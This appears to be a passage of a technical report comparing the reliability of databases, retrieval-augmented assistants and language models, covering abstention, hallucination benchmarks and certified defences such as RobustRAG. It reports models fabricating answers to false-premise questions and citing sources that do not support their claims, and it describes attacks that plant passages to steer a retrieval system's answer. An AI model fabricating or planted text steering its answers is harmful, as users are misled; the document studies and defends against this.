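A question can contain a false assumption, such as asking which prize a non-existent author won. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) put 110 such questions to a language model that runs on users' own devices. The model abstained on 34 and made up answers to the other 76, or 69 percent. Comparable small models from the Gemma and Llama families made up answers to about 26 and 13 percent. The on-device model wrongly refused only one of 150 answerable questions, so its difficulty in abstaining correctly was specific to false assumptions.

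False assumptions in real questions are harder to catch. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* used 500 questions with a false assumption and 500 without, all from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. When Qwen2.5-7B was asked directly whether each question's premise was sound, its average score was 0.93 for the sound questions and 0.84 for the others. This check had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.67 for four models and was worse than chance for a fifth. With a signal this weak, a threshold certified to keep out false premises would also reject many sound questions.

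The false detail can also be in the background that the user supplies. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes an experiment that gave chatbots fictional patient cases, each containing one invented disease, symptom or medical test. The chatbots often explained the invented term confidently. A one-line caution in the prompt greatly reduced this, which suggests that the models can recognize some invented terms when prompted to look for them.

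A user who gets "I don't know" can simply ask again. Suppose a system's replies vary at random and it abstains on a certain question 90 percent of the time. The chance of getting at least one answer in ten independent attempts is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Answers that a system gives only when pressed are likely to be worse than those it gives freely. Zong and colleagues' results with a plain prompt inviting "I don't know" imply that nearly two-thirds of GPT-5 mini's forced guesses were wrong, compared with 22 percent of the answers it gave freely.

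The guarantee from an abstention threshold calibrated on first attempts doesn't extend to repeated attempts at the same question. The designer can store the decision to answer or abstain on each question and reuse it when someone asks again, though a reworded question may get around this. A database program with no time limit gives the same "I don't know" however often someone asks, unless its records change.

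### Voting across documents

Some defences against planted documents come with a proof. The best known is RobustRAG, from *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024). In its simplest form, for multiple-choice questions, the model answers from each retrieved passage separately, and the program returns the answer with the most votes. A planted passage can't affect the model's answers from the other passages, so it controls only one vote, but it also pushes one genuine passage out of the search results.

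Suppose the patient who asked about fasting before her knee operation uses a system that reads ten passages. Without an attack, six passages lead to the answer "six hours", two about drinking water lead to "two hours", and two lead to "I don't know". An attacker wants the system to answer "two hours". The middle columns depend on which genuine passages rank lowest and drop out.

| Planted passages | Genuine votes for "six hours" | Genuine votes for "two hours" | "Two hours" with planted votes | Answer |
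|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 2 | Six hours |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Six hours |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 | Six hours |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | Two hours |

With *k′* planted passages, the answer is safe if its lead among the remaining genuine votes is greater than *k′*. In the third row the lead is 3, so two planted passages cannot change the answer, whatever the attacker writes in them.

The program sees only the totals, since it can't tell which passages are planted. A cautious designer could therefore have it abstain unless

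winner's votes − runner-up's votes > 2*k′*

The factor of 2 is needed because up to *k′* of the winner's votes may be planted, and up to *k′* genuine passages that dropped out might have supported the runner-up. To guard against one planted passage, the lead must be at least 3. Without an attack, the vote is 6 to 2 and passes. With one planted passage, the vote is 5 to 3 and the program abstains. The attacker can no longer make the program answer "two hours", but she can still make it abstain. Even without an attack, the program also abstains whenever the lead is 1 or 2.

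Plain voting doesn't work for free text, because "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" would count as different answers. One version of RobustRAG counts the keywords in each separate answer, keeps the frequent ones, and has the model write a final answer from those alone. Xiang and colleagues calculated how many questions RobustRAG would still answer correctly whatever an attacker wrote in one of ten passages. Their results are given as ranges across two small models and, for short answers, two ways of combining the text.

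| Questions | Right without an attack | Guaranteed right with one planted passage |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, current events | 78–81% | 69–71% |
| Short answers, current events | 61–71% | 31–38% |
| Short answers, Google queries | 53–62% | 26–36% |

On short-answer questions, RobustRAG with Mistral-7B and keyword counting got 61 percent of the Google queries right, but its guarantee covered only 26 percent. Giving only guaranteed answers would therefore lose more than half of the right ones. A live system couldn't apply that filter, because working out whether an answer is guaranteed requires the genuine passages and the correct answer. When five of the ten passages are planted, the guarantee covers no queries. RobustRAG also took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

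On GPT-5.2, Zhurekbay and colleagues found that RobustRAG reduced the success rates of their five attacks from between 40 and 99 percent to between 8 and 37 percent. RobustRAG did worst on multi-step questions, which often need facts from more than one document. AstuteRAG, which has the model check the passages against its own knowledge, reduced the rates on GPT-5.2 further, to between 4 and 12 percent. But with Mistral-7B, one attack on AstuteRAG succeeded up to 86 percent of the time. AstuteRAG has no proven guarantee and depends on the model already knowing something about the subject.

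Other proofs cover less than the answer itself. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, form every possible group of *n* passages from the *K* retrieved and look for the region where most groups lie close together in meaning. With *ε* planted passages, the method needs

C(*K* − *ε*, *n*) > ½ · C(*K*, *n*)

so that more than half of the groups are free of planted text. With ten passages in groups of two, there are 45 groups. Two planted passages leave 28 clean groups, which is enough, but three leave only 21. The proof limits how far planted text can shift the combined meaning that reaches the model, and doesn't establish that the answer is right. In one test with a fifth of the retrieved passages planted, attacks succeeded 1 percent of the time and accuracy was 71 percent.

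*RAGSentinel* (2026) also has a proof that assumes an honest majority. *GuardRAG* (2026), which has no proof, removes clusters of passages that look coordinated. It can miss an attack with only a few planted passages, and it may discard honest documents because they agree with one another.

All these methods count passages, and one person can publish many. If a system reads the top five passages and an attacker's texts fill all five places, no genuine passages are left to count. Giving each publisher one vote would help if the system can reliably identify who published each passage.

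### Controlling who can change a database

A language model sometimes rejects a planted passage because it conflicts with what the model learned in training. A database has no learned knowledge to compare its entries with, so if an intruder changes the number of episodes to 24, the database will return 24 every time, even though the soundness theorem still holds.

An intruder who adds a false allergy entry affects one patient, but a false rule can affect all of them. If the intruder deletes Ivan's penicillin allergy from a list marked as complete, the program answers "No" when someone asks whether he has one. If the database uses consistent query answering, an intruder can also make the program abstain on Ivan's blood group by adding a second one to his record.

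The usual protection is access control, which limits who may add, change or delete each kind of entry. A hospital might let nurses record allergies, let only pharmacists edit drug classes, and require two people to approve a new rule. This safeguard is realistic because far fewer people need to write to such a database than can publish on the web.

Provenance, a record of where each entry came from, allows a further check on every answer. A derivation lists the facts and rules it uses, so the program can look up who entered them. If *T* is the set of entries from approved sources, the program answers a query *q* only when

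*K* ∩ *T* ⊢ *q*

meaning that the approved entries alone are enough to derive it. Suppose an intruder uses a visitor's account to add belongs(ibuprofen, penicillins). The derivation that ibuprofen is unsafe for Ivan needs that entry, so the program abstains. Without negation as failure, unapproved additions can never produce an answer or remove one.

The designer can guard against one corrupt source among the approved ones by requiring two derivations of an answer that share no source. This is the database version of voting, and it sharply lowers coverage if most facts were recorded only once.

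Deletions leave no entry to inspect, but a digital signature on the whole table can reveal them, because the signature no longer matches if anyone removes or alters a row. The program should check the signature before relying on a completeness mark to answer "No". The signature also needs a date that the program checks, or an intruder could restore an old version of the table from before a nurse recorded the allergy.

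These safeguards do not stop a dishonest pharmacist or someone with a stolen password, because a signature shows who approved an entry, not whether it is true. But once staff discover the theft, they can use the provenance records to find every entry made from that account and, if the program logs its derivations, every answer that relied on any of those entries.

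## Measured reliability of symbolic, retrieval-based and neural systems

Most people who use a hospital's assistant are staff and patients with ordinary questions, not attackers. They need to know how often it answers and how often those answers are wrong. Proofs can't provide these rates, so the approaches have to be compared by measuring them. Some tests count false answers as fabricated, while others count claims that a cited source doesn't support.

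### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose the hospital builds a database program, an assistant that searches documents, and an assistant that is only a language model. A fair comparison has to meet four conditions:

- All three systems get the same questions, drawn at random from those people ask, including some that have no answer.
- The database and the search program draw on the same documents. If one has this year's drug list, so does the other.
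- The same grader marks every answer without knowing which system wrote it.
- The hospital reports coverage and selective risk together, at every threshold that a system allows.

The last condition calls for a curve. To draw one, the hospital sorts a system's answers from most to least confident and works down the list, calculating the share of wrong answers so far. Here is an invented example, with each system's normal setting in bold:

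| Coverage | Database: selective risk | Document search: selective risk | Language model: selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | **1%** | 1.5% | 5% |
| 40% | – | 4% | 9% |
| 70% | – | **8%** | 14% |
| 95% | – | – | **20%** |

The search program's risk is eight times the database's at the normal settings but only one and a half times as high at equal coverage. The database has a single entry because it abstains whenever it can't derive an answer, so it has no threshold to lower. The hospital can raise the database's coverage only by adding facts and rules.

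Even at equal coverage, the two systems may answer different questions. The 15 percent that the database answers might all be about drug allergies, which the language model might also get right. The hospital should therefore also compare the systems on the questions that both answered.

Such a test needs about 2,300 answers from each system to have an 80 percent chance of telling a true risk of 1 percent from one of 2 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. A system that answers 15 percent of questions would have to be asked more than 15,000 to give that many answers.

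The curve is an old idea. IBM's engineers plotted one while developing Watson, the question-answering system that in 2011 beat two champions at *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show where a wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns. Their chart showed the share of attempted questions Watson got right against the share it attempted, and included past human winners. Watson gave each candidate answer a confidence score and buzzed in only if the best score passed a threshold, which shifted with the state of the game.

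Contestants can't pass in the last round of *Jeopardy!*. In one such round, Watson had to name a US city from a clue about its airports. The right answer was Chicago, but Watson answered "Toronto", followed by five question marks to show its low confidence.

### How one metric misleads

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test that gives language models short factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. Another model marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the shares of questions in those four groups, then

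accuracy = *c*

net score = 100 · (*c* − *i*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to get right. It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't have the answer. A person reading an answer needs the selective risk, which is the share of given answers that are wrong. If partly correct answers are left out, this is *i*/(*c* + *i*), where *i* is the number of incorrect answers and *c* is the number of correct ones.

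In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) had the highest accuracy, 79 percent, and the highest net score, 67, on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The difference implies that about 12 percent of its replies were wrong, and the remaining 9 percent were abstentions or partly correct. Its selective risk was therefore 12/91, or about 13 percent, and its hallucination rate was 12/21, or about 57 percent.

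The table also includes three models from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Some figures were calculated from the published ones using the formulas above. Coverage excludes partly correct answers.

| Model | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Selective risk | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 91% | 79% | 12% | 13% | 57% | 67 |
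| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 63% | 58% | 5% | 7% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 83% | 65% | 17% | 21% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 50% | 48% | 2% | 4% | 4% | 46 |

Fable 5.2 ranks first by net score and last by hallucination rate, and both figures describe the same replies.

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, as *Jeopardy!* does in effect. A hospital might want a penalty of nine points, which corresponds to answering only when at least 90 percent sure. With that penalty, Argon would score about 29 and Carbon about 16, while Fable 5.2 would score −29 and Opus 5.5 about −91. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 would have scored higher by declining every question.

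Each row of the table is one point on a model's risk-coverage curve, so the table doesn't show that Argon is the better choice for a cautious hospital. At 50 percent coverage, Fable 5.2's risk might be below Argon's 4 percent.

### Low hallucination rates in weak models

A hallucination rate *h* and an accuracy *c* together determine the selective risk, again leaving out partly correct answers:

selective risk = *h*(1 − *c*) / (*c* + *h*(1 − *c*))

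In December 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium reasoning setting had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent. Its accuracy at the high setting was 58 percent. If its accuracy at the medium setting was between 45 and 58 percent, it got about 2 percent of all questions wrong, and its selective risk was between 3 and 5 percent.

LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, ranked third with a rate of 8 percent. Suppose such a model correctly answers 5 percent of the questions and gives wrong answers to 8 percent of the rest, or 7.6 percent of the total. It has then answered 12.6 percent of the questions and got about three-fifths of those wrong. A very small model can rank near the top by declining to answer almost every question, even if users have little reason to trust the few answers it gives.

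Two larger models showed the same effect when the benchmark was released in November 2025. Jackson and colleagues placed Claude 4.5 Haiku in their "higher reliability" group because its hallucination rate was 26 percent, compared with 81 percent for GPT-5 (high). But Haiku got only 16 percent of the questions right, and GPT-5 got 39 percent. Their selective risks work out to about 58 percent for Haiku and 56 percent for GPT-5, so an answer from Haiku was no more likely to be right than one from GPT-5.

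Systems with similar net scores can also differ in how often their answers are wrong. On the older version of the test, GPT-6 Astra scored 43 and Argon 42, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Astra got 63 percent of the questions right with a hallucination rate of 51 percent, and Argon got 50 percent right with a rate of 15 percent. About 23 percent of the answers Astra gave were therefore wrong, compared with about 13 percent of Argon's.

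Argon's hallucination rate was 15 percent on those questions and 4 percent on the new set a month later, and its selective risk fell from 13 to 4 percent.

The leaderboard has some further limits:

- Models get 3,000 questions, once each, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* explains. Sampling error alone puts a margin of about 2.4 points either side of Fable 5.2's net score, so its three best settings, at 67, 65 and 64, are hard to tell apart.
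- Fable 5.2's entry carries the label "Default Fallback", which means that the score may not be the work of one model. For the earlier Fable 5, another model, Opus 4.8, answered 9 percent of the questions, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June.
- A model that always abstains scores zero. At launch, that would have put it fourth out of 36 models, because only three scored above zero.

The best net score at launch was 4.8, from Claude 4.1 Opus. It rose to 67 in about a year, even though the newer version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy. Models now know more and are better at judging when to decline.

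### The effect of web search

Search tools have made some older tests nearly useless for comparing leading models. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-thinking with web search correctly answers 95.1 percent of the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA. About 3 percent of the questions may be faulty, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher.

Other collections are harder. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, a machine-written summary of Google's FACTS benchmark, reports that the best models get about a third of facts wrong and that search tools help. Converting that figure to a selective risk would require knowing how many of those failures were abstentions.

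Fan and colleagues built a test that remains hard for models even when they can use search. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model has to cite a source for every factual claim. A program then finds the source, reads the full text where it can, and marks the claim as hallucinated if the source is wrong or doesn't support it. "Fabricated" therefore means unsupported here. In programming, where citations are rare, the program looks for invented software packages and functions, and fails the whole reply if it finds one.

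| Hallucination rate | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus 4.5, mostly through large gains in research and medicine. With search, GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse in law and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse in programming, though both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

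The rates without search overstate how much of what these models write is false. A model without search has to cite from memory, so a true claim with a misremembered source counts as a hallucination. On the research questions, Fan and colleagues separate the two faults:

| Research questions | Wrong or invented source | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
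| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

With search, nearly all the sources are real, but about half the time GPT-5.2-thinking still attributes claims to them that they don't support. One cause is that many papers exist mainly as PDFs, which the models can't open from a search link. GPT-5.2 also cites more research papers, while Claude cites more encyclopedias, so part of the gap between them may come from their choice of sources. A fair comparison therefore fixes the sources in advance.

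The automatic judge agreed with people on 87.9 percent of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, and two human annotators agreed with each other on 92.5 percent. The error rates are reliable enough to show the effect of search, but not to rank models that differ by two or three points. The main test results also omit how often the models declined to answer, so they give error rates without coverage.

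A smaller experiment in the same paper measures abstention with 350 short questions about artworks and research papers, some real but little-known and others invented. The models declined more often when the item was invented and gave more false answers when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves enough of a trace in the training text to make a guess worthwhile, while an invented one leaves none. If so, a test made of invented names will overestimate how well a model declines the obscure questions people really ask.

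GPT-5.2 abstained much more with reasoning switched on, especially on obscure items, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less. This difference is evidence against a general rule that reasoning training reduces abstention, which the *AbstentionBench* results had suggested.

Even a model that reads its sources well depends on what the search finds. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford University and the company Together AI tested six models with search tools on questions about the news. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* reports that finding the relevant reports was the weakest step. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* points to one likely reason. Six chatbots relied heavily on English-language sources even for news in other languages, and cited English Wikipedia more than any other site. Those pages may give different figures from the local reports.

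### Abstention and errors on obscure subjects

Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) drew subjects at random from Wikidata for *KGHaluBench* to test models on subjects that few people ask about. For each subject, the model had to write a short overview that included three specific facts, such as a person's occupation, place of birth and children. A program first checked whether the model had declined to answer, then whether the overview was about the right subject, and finally whether it stated the three facts correctly. They tested 25 models, mostly from 2025, on ten sets of 150 questions.

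| Model | Abstained | Answers about the wrong subject | Requested facts wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 10.8% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 8.2% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.7% | 7.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4% | 13.0% | 32.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% | 43.6% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.5% | 60.2% | 51.7% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 55.9% | 49.6% | 52.3% |

The third column leaves out abstentions, and the last covers only answers about the right subject.

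A model's abstention rate is a poor predictor of the quality of its answers. GPT-oss-20B declined more than half the questions, and half of its remaining answers were about the wrong subject. GPT-4.1 almost never declined and did better than Claude Sonnet 4, which declined half the time. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini answered about the wrong subject at nearly the same rate, but GPT-5 answered 90 percent of the questions and GPT-5 mini only 50 percent.

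The two small models, Llama and Gemma, come close to a controlled comparison. Each gave an answer about the right subject to 38.8 percent of the questions, but Llama gave an answer about the wrong subject to 30 percent and Gemma to 59 percent. Llama's extra abstentions seem to have replaced wrong answers without reducing the number of right ones, at least when answers are judged only by their subject.

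The last column is harder to interpret because omitting a requested fact counts the same as getting it wrong. An overview that leaves out a person's children, for example, is marked down even though it contains no fabrication. The automatic checks agreed with human judgment 79 percent of the time on the subject and 88 percent on the facts, so gaps of a few points mean little.

Like the net score, the benchmark's main score can favour abstention. Each question is worth up to three points and an abstention earns one, so a program that always abstained would score 33 percent before the adjustment for difficulty. That is higher than the scores of six of the 25 models.

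### Answers that change between days

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports on a 2026 test in which the British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, whereas benchmarks usually ask each question once. The charity's staff marked the replies by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* reports that the test covered five models.

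Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind any of the sensitive questions. But the models sometimes gave outdated information as current, or presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In a few cases, they answered the same question inconsistently, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

If a chatbot gets a certain question wrong one day in five, a test on a single day has an 80 percent chance of missing the fault, and a user who checks the answer once may trust it for months. Averages over thousands of questions are much steadier, because changes in individual answers tend to cancel out. When Jackson and colleagues repeated their test ten times on a sample of models, the net scores hardly changed.

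Averages don't protect against a change that affects many questions at once, such as a new model version or a different search index. Such a change also voids any statistical guarantee. A hospital that buys access to a commercial chatbot often can't prevent these changes, so it needs to check the chatbot regularly.

Asking the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks gives about 1,500 answers per chatbot. The results are good evidence that answers change, but weak evidence about the overall error rate, because daily repetition can't replace a wide range of questions.

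### Comparing the three approaches directly

*KGHaluBench* would favor a knowledge graph over a language model because its answer key comes from Wikidata. A program that looked up each fact there would be marked right on nearly every question, including any that Wikidata has wrong. A test made from questions on the open web has the opposite bias, because most of them would match no record in a specialized database such as a hospital's. A fair test has to take its questions from users and its answer key from a source other than the database being tested.

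The closest comparison between curated records and open search comes from fact-checking. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports tests of mainstream commercial models and concludes that adding a curated database of evidence is currently the most promising approach, while web search also shows some potential. Most of the claims were older than the test, which favours a curated database because there had been time to add the evidence. The language model still writes the verdict, so retrieving from better sources carries no logical guarantee.

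Among tests of symbolic methods, Amazon's test on written policies meets more of the conditions than most because every method judged the same cases against the same policies. When three translations had to agree, the solver's approvals were wrong somewhat less often than those of a language model judging alone, but the difference could easily be chance. The language model also approved more than twice as many answers, and it might have had the lower error rate at equal coverage. The test can't settle this because it gives each method's error rate at only one level of coverage.

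None of these comparisons tests a database, a search system and a plain language model on the same questions and reports a risk-coverage curve for each. Figures from separate tests can't be reliably compared. Among the designs *TrustSQL* tested on a flight database, the one with the highest coverage had a selective risk of 19 percent, while Fable 5.2 had 13 percent on *AA-Omniscience*, but the first used GPT-3.5 to write its queries and the two sets of questions are unrelated.

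The evidence does support a comparison of what each approach is meant to guarantee and how it tends to fail. Retrieval-based and neural systems can also use a calibrated threshold, which provides a statistical guarantee not listed in the table.

| | Symbolic | Retrieval-based | Neural alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is guaranteed | Each answer follows from the stored facts and rules | Nothing about an answer that a language model writes; exact wording if a program only copies passages | Nothing about any single answer |
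| On what condition | For the answer to be true: correct facts, rules, completeness marks and reading of the question | For a copied passage to be a true answer: a correct source that fits the question | None that would make a single answer certain |
| Typical coverage | High for questions that fit the records, very low for open questions; 10 to 96 percent of answerable flight questions when a model wrote the queries | Varies with the search; many tests don't report it, and five models declined 50 to 73 percent of questions when the passages were insufficient | 50 to 91 percent for four leading models on *AA-Omniscience* |
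| Typical failure | A mistranslated question, a false record, or a "No" based on incomplete records | A real source that doesn't support the claim, or a false source that does | A confident false answer about an obscure or changed fact |
| Strength of evidence | Proof for the derivation; a few tests of one or two thousand cases for translation | Many tests, but few that give coverage and selective risk together | Large, recent tests of short answers, usually at one setting per model |
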